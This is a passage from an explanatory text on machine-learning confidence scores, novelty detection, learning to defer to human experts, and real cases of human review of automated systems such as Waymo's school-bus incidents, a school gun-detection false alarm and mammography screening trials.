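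Heng and Soh tested the scores on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, using ImageNet photographs and six variants, including sketches and corrupted images. They also tested the scores on a smaller language model, using product reviews, some of which differed from its training data. The figures below are AURC, the selective error averaged over all levels of coverage, as described in the last section.

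| Score | Pictures | Shifted reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest softmax share | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Distance to training examples | 9.8% | 21.3% |
| Likelihood ratio from distances | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| Gap between the top two raw scores | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| Likelihood ratio and gap combined | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Comparing an input's distances to examples the classifier got right and wrong worked much better than using a single distance. But the gap between the top two raw scores, which needs no stored examples, did slightly better than this likelihood ratio alone. On reviews, combining the two gained almost nothing over softmax. Heng and Soh also prove that the highest softmax share is an optimal score if it equals the true chance of being right for every input, so more elaborate scores can help only where that confidence is wrong.

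In Gogulapati's comparison, confidence was also better than distance at finding errors on familiar data. Confidence, measured as the highest softmax share, had a 92.3% chance of ranking a wrong answer as less reliable than a right one, compared with 82.2% for distance and 88.1% for a combination of softmax, entropy and distance. The 5,000 pictures ranked safest included 8 errors when ranked by softmax, 48 by distance and 34 by the combination.

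Gogulapati then set thresholds with a statistical guarantee of at most 5% error, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. With 1,000 labelled pictures to set the thresholds, the classifier could accept 84.8% of the test pictures using softmax and 62.0% using distance. With 250 labelled pictures, no threshold on distance could meet the target.

These results come from one training run and a simple distance to the average of the predicted category. All the test pictures were of familiar kinds, so the experiment did not test whether distance can detect strange inputs. It suggests that designers should be wary of adding a novelty score to a confidence score that already works well. They could instead set a separate cut-off for each score.

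### The wrong-question objection

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the underlying problem. A confidence score measures doubt about which known category fits, and a distance measures how unusual the network's representation is. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different source. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks may never learn the features that distinguish a dog from both.

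To estimate how much information the networks' representations contain, the researchers gave a simple detector labelled examples of both familiar and new pictures, which a real detector would not have. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, this detector ranked a familiar and a new picture in the wrong order more than 5% of the time on a difficult test. Ordinary detectors did worse because they could not identify which of the network's internal numbers mattered. Choosing the most useful numbers for each collection of new pictures raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by more than 10 percentage points on average, but numbers chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

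The paper also examines the usual remedies:

- **An "other" category.** The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training the model to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar categories.
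- **Ensembles and similar methods.** As training data grow, the plausible models agree more, even about strange inputs, so their disagreement becomes less useful for detection.
- **Modelling how common each input is.** Suppose familiar readings centre on 0 and new ones on 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar readings finds −2 and 2 equally unusual, even though nearly all readings near −2 are familiar.

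One reply is that the 5% figure applies to a simple detector using one layer of one network. A separate model trained on a wider range of pictures may recognize dogs even if the classifier can't, and Li and colleagues agree that broad training generally helps.

A weak detector can also be worth using. Suppose an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, as in the last section, and that 20 of 1,000 cases are strange and the classifier would get them all wrong. A detector that flags 40% of strange inputs and 5% of familiar ones would catch 8 errors, saving 800, and send 57 cases to review, costing 285. If only 5 cases were strange, it would save 200 and cost about 260. Whether to use the detector therefore depends on how common strange inputs are, which designers may not know.

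Changing the classifier can change the detector's performance too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. Average detection performance first improved as the versions became more accurate, then got worse. Developers who replace a classifier with a more accurate one should therefore test the detector again.

### When novelty can be learned at all

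A detector has to learn to recognize new kinds of input from examples of familiar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that this is impossible under several sets of conditions, though they note that some may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that it can be impossible even when familiar and new inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps where new inputs could lie.

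Detection becomes possible if a known gap separates familiar inputs from new ones. Suppose every new speed differs from every familiar speed by more than 1 metre per second, and the training examples are 2, 5 and 9. The detector can safely accept speeds of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 8 to 10. It will flag a familiar speed of 7 as new until it receives an example nearby, but it will never accept a new speed. More examples gradually reduce the false alarms. The dog experiment shows that an image classifier's representations may have no such gap.

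### What withholding answers can guarantee

PQ learning avoids the need for a gap by using unlabelled examples of the new inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced it for cases in which training inputs come from one distribution, $P$, and the inputs in use come from any other, $Q$. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$, and may decline to answer. With high probability, the result must satisfy

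$$\Pr_Q[\text{answers and is wrong}] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_P[\text{declines}] \le \varepsilon$$

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier on the labelled data. It then searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It declines to answer wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no large disagreement remains.

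Suppose a program labels an object as a cyclist if its speed falls within a certain range. In training, the cyclists moved at 4 to 10 metres per second and nothing moved faster. A range of 3 to 10 fits these data, and so does a range of 3 to 40. If many of the new objects move at 30, the Rejectron algorithm detects that the two ranges give them different labels and leaves them unclassified. A confidence score for "cyclist" would have been close to its maximum for these objects.

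Looking at many inputs together also helps when each one seems normal on its own. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might look normal individually but suspicious as a group. An attacker who finds an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence can submit it repeatedly, and a system that scores each input separately will accept the error every time.

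The guarantee has several limitations. The system needs a batch of new inputs before it can decide which to decline, so the decision may come too late for the first of them. The right answer for each input must also stay the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover the shop's decision to move damaged goods to another team. Even the best achievable guarantee improves slowly with more data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing $\varepsilon$ to a tenth takes about 100 times as many labelled examples, compared with 10 times in ordinary learning without a shift.

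The formula also puts no fixed limit on how many new inputs the system may decline. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, explain that no such limit is possible in general, because $P$ and $Q$ may not overlap at all. If 70% of the new inputs are like the training data, 30% are entirely different and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the system may decline up to 31%. The first condition counts errors as a share of all new inputs, including the declined ones. A system with an $\varepsilon$ of 5% that answers only 10% of the new inputs could therefore be wrong on half its answers.

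The original guarantee assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is always right. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best one is wrong 1% of the time, errors and rejections cannot in general be pushed below a level on the order of 10%, the square root of 1%.

Computation is another obstacle. Kalai and Kanade show that an efficient algorithm for PQ learning, even for some simple rules such as "A and B and C", would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Faster algorithms exist when the training inputs follow a known, simple distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends these to more complicated rules, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", with running times close to those of ordinary learning. Real photographs and messages don't follow such distributions, so these results mainly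 show what is possible in principle.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) apply the same idea to sequences of actions, such as driving. Their system follows one learned policy and compares it at each step with a small set of others that fit the training data equally well. It stops at the first disagreement, before taking an action that the training data do not determine.

### Checks that need no learned detector

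Simpler checks can catch some bad inputs before the system acts on the classifier's answer. A program can test whether a camera is sending new frames, whether the picture is sharp enough, and whether a reading is physically possible. A frozen camera may keep sending an ordinary picture of an empty road. A novelty detector would accept that picture, but identical pixels in 50 successive frames would reveal the fault.

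Comparing two sensors can also reveal a wrong reading. If a camera places a lorry 60 metres ahead and radar places it at 20, at least one is wrong, even if both readings look normal. This works best when the sensors fail for different reasons. Low sun can blind two cameras at once, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that either is right.

Other checks track how an object's label changes over time. The Uber car's software kept changing its label for the woman in Tempe. A rule that flags objects with unstable labels would not have needed training examples of people pushing bicycles. It would also flag some harmless objects, so designers would have to choose how many label changes to allow.

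A tennis point begins with a serve, and once the opponent has returned it, no later shot in that point can be a serve, so a line-calling system could block any "fault" call after a return. In the Fritz–Khachanov point, Khachanov had already returned the ball when Fritz hit the forehand, so this rule would have stopped the call if the system had recorded the earlier shots.

But the club said the system had not recognised the start of the point. If its record contained no serve and no return, the forehand would have counted as the first shot, and the rule would have allowed the label "serve". The rule would not have caught the error because it relied on the same faulty record as the call.

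A better check would use evidence that doesn't depend on the system detecting that a point has begun. It could block a "fault" call if the ball had crossed the net towards the supposed server within the previous two seconds. This might occasionally block a correct call, such as when a player knocks a spare ball across the net just before a serve. It would also fail if ball tracking had not started, so the evidence would have to come from a camera that runs throughout the match.

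## Deciding which cases a person should judge

Low confidence is a sign that the machine may be wrong, but it doesn't show that a person would do better. A person shown the blurred speed-limit sign, for example, may also have to guess between 30 and 80. Chow's rule, as applied earlier, avoids this problem by assuming that the reviewer is always right. Without that assumption, the system has to compare the machine's chance of being right with the person's.

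### The comparative rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that a team of one machine and one person makes the fewest errors when each case goes to whichever of them is more likely to get it right. Asking a person usually costs something as well. Let $p$ be the machine's chance of being right on a case, $q$ the person's chance, and $c$ the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should defer when

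$$q - c > p$$

Here are three cases in which asking is free.

| Case | Machine | Person | Who should decide | Who decides with a threshold of 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | Machine | Machine |
| B | 0.90 | 0.99 | Person | Machine |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | Machine | Person |

The threshold assigns only case A correctly. It leaves case B with the machine, although a person would almost certainly be right, and sends case C to a person who is slightly more likely than the machine to be wrong. No other threshold assigns all three correctly, because the machine's confidence is the same for A, which should stay with the machine, and B, which should go to a person.

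A case like B can arise when the person has information that the machine lacks, as the Wimbledon umpire did. Mozannar and Sontag mention information that privacy rules keep from the machine.

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, $c$ is 0.05. Case B still goes to the person, because 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94. If a review costs 10, the person's side of the comparison falls to 0.89, so the machine should decide. If the person is always right, $q$ is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's.

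### When reviewers have limited time

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 messages a day and its staff can review 100. An error costs 100 and a review costs 5, as before. The expected gain from a review is $q - p - c$.

| Messages | Number | Machine | Staff | Expected gain per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too vague to sort | 100 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Unusual wording | 80 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
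| About recent events that staff know of | 50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary | 770 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.06 |

The staff should review the 80 messages with unusual wording and 20 of those about recent events, which would prevent about 18 errors a day. If they started with the machine's lowest-confidence answers instead, they would spend the whole day on vague messages and prevent 7 errors. Muric and Minton advise starting with the cases scored closest to 0.5 because they assume a perfect reviewer, who would prevent the most errors where the machine's confidence is lowest.

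The ranking also shows the value of adding staff. The next review would be of another message about recent events, which would save 9 in expected errors and cost 5. After those messages ran out, each review of a vague message would save 7. Reviewing ordinary messages would add errors, so the shop has no use for more than 230 reviews a day.

Messages arrive throughout the day, so the system can't rank them all before choosing. It can instead set a minimum expected gain based on previous days. If the minimum is too low, the staff may run out of time before the messages most worth reviewing arrive, and if it is too high, they will have time left over.

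### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

The system has to estimate the person's chance of being right from past decisions. Each training record contains an input $x$, the right answer $y$ and the person's answer $m$. Learning to defer uses these records to train a classifier $h$ and a deferral rule $r$, where $r(x) = 1$ means that the person decides. The joint loss is

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\} + \mathbf{1}\{m \neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\big]$$

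Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the error rate of the machine and the person as a team.

A simpler approach is to train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to do well on everything, because some of its limited capacity goes to cases that the person will handle anyway.

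For example, suppose 60% of cases are of a kind that the person always gets right, and the person gets 70% of the others right. A small classifier can be either 75% accurate on both kinds or 50% accurate on the first kind and 95% on the second. If the classifier is trained alone, training will favor the first option, because its average accuracy is 75% instead of 68%. But if the person takes the first kind of case and the classifier takes the rest, the team is right 90% of the time with the first option and 98% with the second.

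The joint loss is hard to minimise directly. Most small adjustments to the model don't change any decision, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust. Muric and Minton cite a 2023 proof that finding the best pair of linear rules is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a surrogate loss, a smoother formula that is easier to minimise and leads to the same decisions. They add "defer" to the list of categories, so that softmax gives it a share too. If $z_y$ is the share for the right category and $z_d$ the share for "defer", the loss on one record is

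$$-\ln z_y - \mathbf{1}\{m = y\}\,\ln z_d$$

The first term is the ordinary training penalty. The second applies only if the person was right, and it rewards the model for giving "defer" a larger share. Suppose the right category has a share of 0.5 and "defer" has 0.3. The loss is 0.69 if the person was wrong and 1.90 if the person was right. In the second case, training pushes both shares up, but all the shares must add up to 1, so a larger share for one leaves less for the other.

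Averaged over many records, the surrogate loss is lowest when the top category has a share of $p/(1+q)$ and "defer" has a share of $q/(1+q)$. Both have the same denominator, so "defer" has the larger share exactly when $q$ is larger than $p$. In case B, the shares are 0.45 for the top category and 0.50 for "defer", so the system defers. In case C, they are 0.39 and 0.35, so the machine decides.

This result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach the minimum. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) notes later work showing that, when the model is limited, minimising the surrogate loss can miss a classifier and deferral rule that would make no errors together, even if the model could represent them. This weakness is significant because limited models gain most from joint training.

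### Adding deferral to a finished model

Many developers can't retrain the classifier because retraining is too expensive or another company owns it. Mao describes a two-stage approach in which developers train a classifier in the usual way and then train only the deferral rule.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the best rule for a fixed classifier, which is to defer when the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. This is the comparative rule extended to errors of unequal seriousness. They warn that simple rules based on the classifier's scores can fail when the experts are specialists, since a low score doesn't show whether the case falls within an expert's speciality.

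Their own method works out which mix of cases would suit the machine best and which would suit the expert best. It defers a case to the expert when the case is much more typical of the expert's mix than of the machine's. Designers can change how often the system defers without retraining it, which is useful if the number of available reviewers varies.

If deferral is added later, the classifier can't specialise in the cases people find hard, so the team in the example above would stay at 90% accuracy.

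### Too few human decisions

The comparative rule uses the probability that a person is right, which the system has to estimate from groups of similar cases because a single decision shows only whether the person was right that time. If a reviewer was right on 90 of 100 similar cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. If the machine's probability of being right is 90%, that range is too wide to show which of them should decide.

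Edge cases make this harder because there are few similar cases to group. For an input unlike anything in the records, neither $p$ nor $q$ is reliable, so designers may have to set a general rule that people judge such cases.

Once the system is in use, it also collects data on how people perform only for the cases it defers. If it underestimates the reviewers on some kind of case, it may never defer one, and so never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

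### Several experts with different skills

When several experts are available, the system should choose the one whose chance of being right, minus the cost of asking, is highest, and then compare that person with the machine. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that extending the 2020 surrogate loss in the obvious way causes problems in training.

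That version adds a term for every expert who was right. A case that six of eight experts got right therefore has seven times as much influence on training as it would in an ordinary classifier. Most experts tend to be right about easy cases, so training concentrates on those and neglects the ones where the choice of expert matters most.

One proposed remedy looks at the experts who were right and rewards only the one with the highest current score. But all the options share one softmax, so raising that expert's score lowers the others, including those of other experts who were right. An expert who starts slightly ahead can keep getting the reward, and the system may never learn to use a specialist who is needed only for rare cases.

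Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of being right separately, so raising one expert's estimate doesn't lower another's. In their tests on artificial data and three real benchmarks, this was the only method that stayed stable as the number of experts grew, kept using rare specialists, and improved on the classifier alone on every real benchmark.

A person's accuracy also depends on what information they receive. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and decides whether to get extra information for them. Suppose one fraud investigator is right 88% of the time with or without a customer's payment history, and another is right 80% of the time without it and 95% with it. If the system deducts 0.05 for getting the history, the second investigator becomes the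 better choice, scoring 0.90 with the history against the first investigator's 0.88 without it.

### Experts who change

The methods described so far assume that a person's accuracy on a given kind of case stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists' specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

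Mou and colleagues let the person's chance of being right vary over time, replacing the fixed $q$ with $q_t$. They tested two ways of learning it. One trains a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence, such as the tenth case of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, which retains information about earlier cases and whether the person was right on the deferred ones.

For the main experiment, the researchers took accuracy curves from three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and simulated experts whose accuracy followed those curves over 50 pictures. The table shows the combined accuracy of the machine and the simulated expert.

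| Deferral rule | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate rule for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from the network learning how an expert's accuracy usually declines. Telling the network whether the expert had been right added at most 0.4 points, because the simulated experts followed the same curves in training and testing. This feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the largest reported gain was still about 0.6 points.

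The researchers also replayed the three people's real answers in their original order. Compared with the rule that ignores time, the recurrent network improved results by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Two further tests used only simulated experts. On chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist grew tired during each working day, following a pattern from a fatigue study. The average chance that the system scored an X-ray with a medical finding higher than one without it rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. On abusive tweets, the recurrent network raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

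These tests probably overstate the benefit in ordinary work. The researchers exaggerated the radiologist's decline so that they could tell the methods apart, and for the tweets they chose expert accuracy curves that crossed the classifier's accuracy at least once. A person who tires but always remains better than the machine should get the same cases, so tracking their decline would not help. The simulated experts' accuracy also depended only on time, whereas fatigue may affect difficult cases more than easy ones.

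A system that stops deferring to a tired person won't detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring to the person occasionally to check whether they have recovered. They also warn that employers could use records of individual workers' accuracy to monitor them.

### CoDoC: testing deferral on old records

In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* paper, researchers at Google and elsewhere tested deferral on medical images. Their system, CoDoC, adds a deferral rule to a diagnostic model without changing the model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in an earlier preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*.

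CoDoC's only input for an image is the diagnostic model's score. It learns from past cases that each include the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true result, such as a biopsy result. It compares how likely the model and the clinicians are to be right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at scores where it estimates they are more likely to be right. Designers can choose how to balance missed disease against false alarms.

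The estimates can be unreliable when there are few past cases, because many cut-offs may fit those cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but with fewer than 1,000 cases it did better than searching for the best cut-offs.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram there, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this whole procedure, the number of readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The preprint reports 25% fewer false positives with no loss in the share of cancers found, but its rounded specificity figures, 96.1% for the clinicians and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction of about 20%.

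CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic model was less reliable, even though age wasn't one of its inputs. But it can use only differences that affect the score. If cases A and B were equally common and had the same score, the person would average 92% accuracy at that score and the machine 90%, so CoDoC would defer both.

This limit appeared in a test on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial tuberculosis screening systems but did not help the two most accurate ones. Those two barely improved even when the researchers let a more flexible version of CoDoC learn from the test answers, so their scores held almost no information about when a radiologist would do better.

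Unlike a live trial, old records contain the clinicians' decision for every image, including those that CoDoC would have kept, so the researchers could calculate the result of any deferral rule. But the clinicians made those decisions while reading all the images in the usual way, and they might perform differently if they saw only the cases that a machine had passed to them. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore described the medical settings as hypothetical.

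### MASAI: a randomised trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in working breast-screening clinics. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

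Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, including interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, as summarised by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

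| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower in the AI group, which is about what the routing rule would produce. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, an average of 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2.

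The estimate of 12% fewer interval cancers is uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly met that standard.

The rise in detection is clearer, but some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping the women. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain the whole gain. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

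MASAI gives stronger evidence than CoDoC about what happens in a working clinic, but it did not test whether a machine can decide cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial tested allocating the second reading by the risk of cancer instead of by comparing the machine's accuracy with a person's. It also can't separate the effect of this routing from the help the software gave radiologists in detecting cancers.

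A Spanish study came closer to testing deferral by letting AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms. The strategy detected about 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. Detection could rise overall even if the AI missed cancers among the women it cleared, so counting interval cancers in that group would test its decisions more directly.

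## How well human reviewers correct the machine

A deferral rule needs an estimate of how likely a person is to be right, and that depends partly on how the case reaches them. A radiologist at a workstation and a school principal reading a text message are both human reviewers, but they are not equally likely to catch an error. Human review can be relied on to correct a machine only if several things are true:

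- The reviewer sees enough to judge the case.
- The reviewer has enough time.
- The reviewer judges independently of the machine's answer.
- The reviewer knows something about the case that the machine doesn't, or interprets the same evidence better.
- The reviewer's judgement decides what happens next.

One missing condition can be enough to make the review fail.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a vehicle with an automated driving system passing a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street when it stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, and Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals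 to stop and stay stopped.

An empty Waymo robotaxi coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. It sent a question to a remote agent, a person who advises driverless cars from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other cars had passed the bus by the time the agent, in Novi, Michigan, incorrectly answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past with the stop arms still out, and so did the car behind it. There was no crash.

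The preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered a factual question incorrectly. The agent may have had a poor view, answered in a hurry or misread the question, which combined two questions in one. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. An agent who sees only the car's camera images also has no more information than the car, unlike the Wimbledon umpire, who had watched the whole rally.

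The software contributed to the mistake by driving on after a single "No", although it had already stopped for the bus. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time whether the signals are on or off. In 1,000 such stops, 900 buses have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 45 of them. They correctly answer "No" for 95 of the other 100. A "No" is therefore wrong in 45 of 140 cases, or 32%, which is far too often to justify driving past children. A system should weigh a reviewer's answer against the evidence that prompted the question, especially when waiting does little harm.

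Waymo's cars had been illegally passing school buses for months when the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that it said it had already installed by mid-November, but the violations continued. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

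The NTSB has described an agent's wrong answer in only one of these violations, so the evidence doesn't support blaming remote agents for all of them. NHTSA describes the defect as cars passing a bus after initially slowing or stopping. The robotaxi on East Oltorf Street did the same, so an agent's error and a software fault can look identical from the roadside. Investigators need the messages between the car and the agent to tell them apart. A software update that makes cars stop more reliably would not prevent a violation if an agent then told the car it could go.

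The public knows little about how often agents intervene. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies, and all refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The delay between car and agent varied widely, and each company set its own safety limit for it. Markey also found that Waymo used agents overseas and that many of its agents had no US driving licence, though neither finding explains an error made in Michigan.

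In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman points out that Waymo refused a request from Austin's school district to stop operating while school buses were running. Stopping would have avoided the risk without depending on either the software or an agent. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers.

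### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers, one of them a 16-year-old with a bag of Doritos, were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert Gun Detect, software that searches images for objects resembling firearms. The company's staff review alerts above a set threshold before schools receive them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The students have since sued, alleging that the software flagged an image of the bag with 90% confidence and that the company's reviewers approved it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

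The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which comes from the complaint.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
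| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Officers with guns drawn ordered the teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun.

The three officials who cancelled the alert were the school district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a county police sergeant. But the alert had gone to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police, according to an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported by The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The principal opened the link in the text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message.

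Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was also told it had been cancelled. The students' lawsuit alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, and no court has yet ruled on the claim. The officers who came to the school were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Nobody appears to have told them that the alert had been cancelled, even though a sergeant in their own department had helped cancel it.

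The lawsuit also says that these officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that when they looked at it after the search, several thought it showed a bag. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag.

According to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the school superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do" because it sent an alert for people to check. The officials who checked it reached the right answer within two minutes, but the police response did not depend on their answer. The district says other staff receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", yet any of them could call the police.

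A safer system would first send each alert only to the people who review it, and tell everyone else after a reviewer had confirmed it. If the reviewers did not respond within, say, a minute, the system could send the alert more widely, because a delay could be deadly if the gun were real. The page with the picture could also show in large letters that the alert was cancelled. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training staff and police twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports from the same investigation that the district no longer controls the alert once the police are involved. The students want a court to stop the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating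 cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

### Four minutes a case

Reviewers often have too little time. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles checks up to 30,000 such requests a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, according to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A file averages about 55 pages and has to meet more than a dozen legal requirements.

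The researchers checked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, defects should have ruled out a judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The sample included 92 requests chosen without regard to the outcome. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

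The researchers then built an assistant that splits each requirement into narrow questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. For each question, the assistant gives a recommendation and links to the supporting passages. They trained 66 law students, randomly gave half access to the assistant, and had each student review twelve cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The table shows accuracy on four of the seven requirements.

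| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

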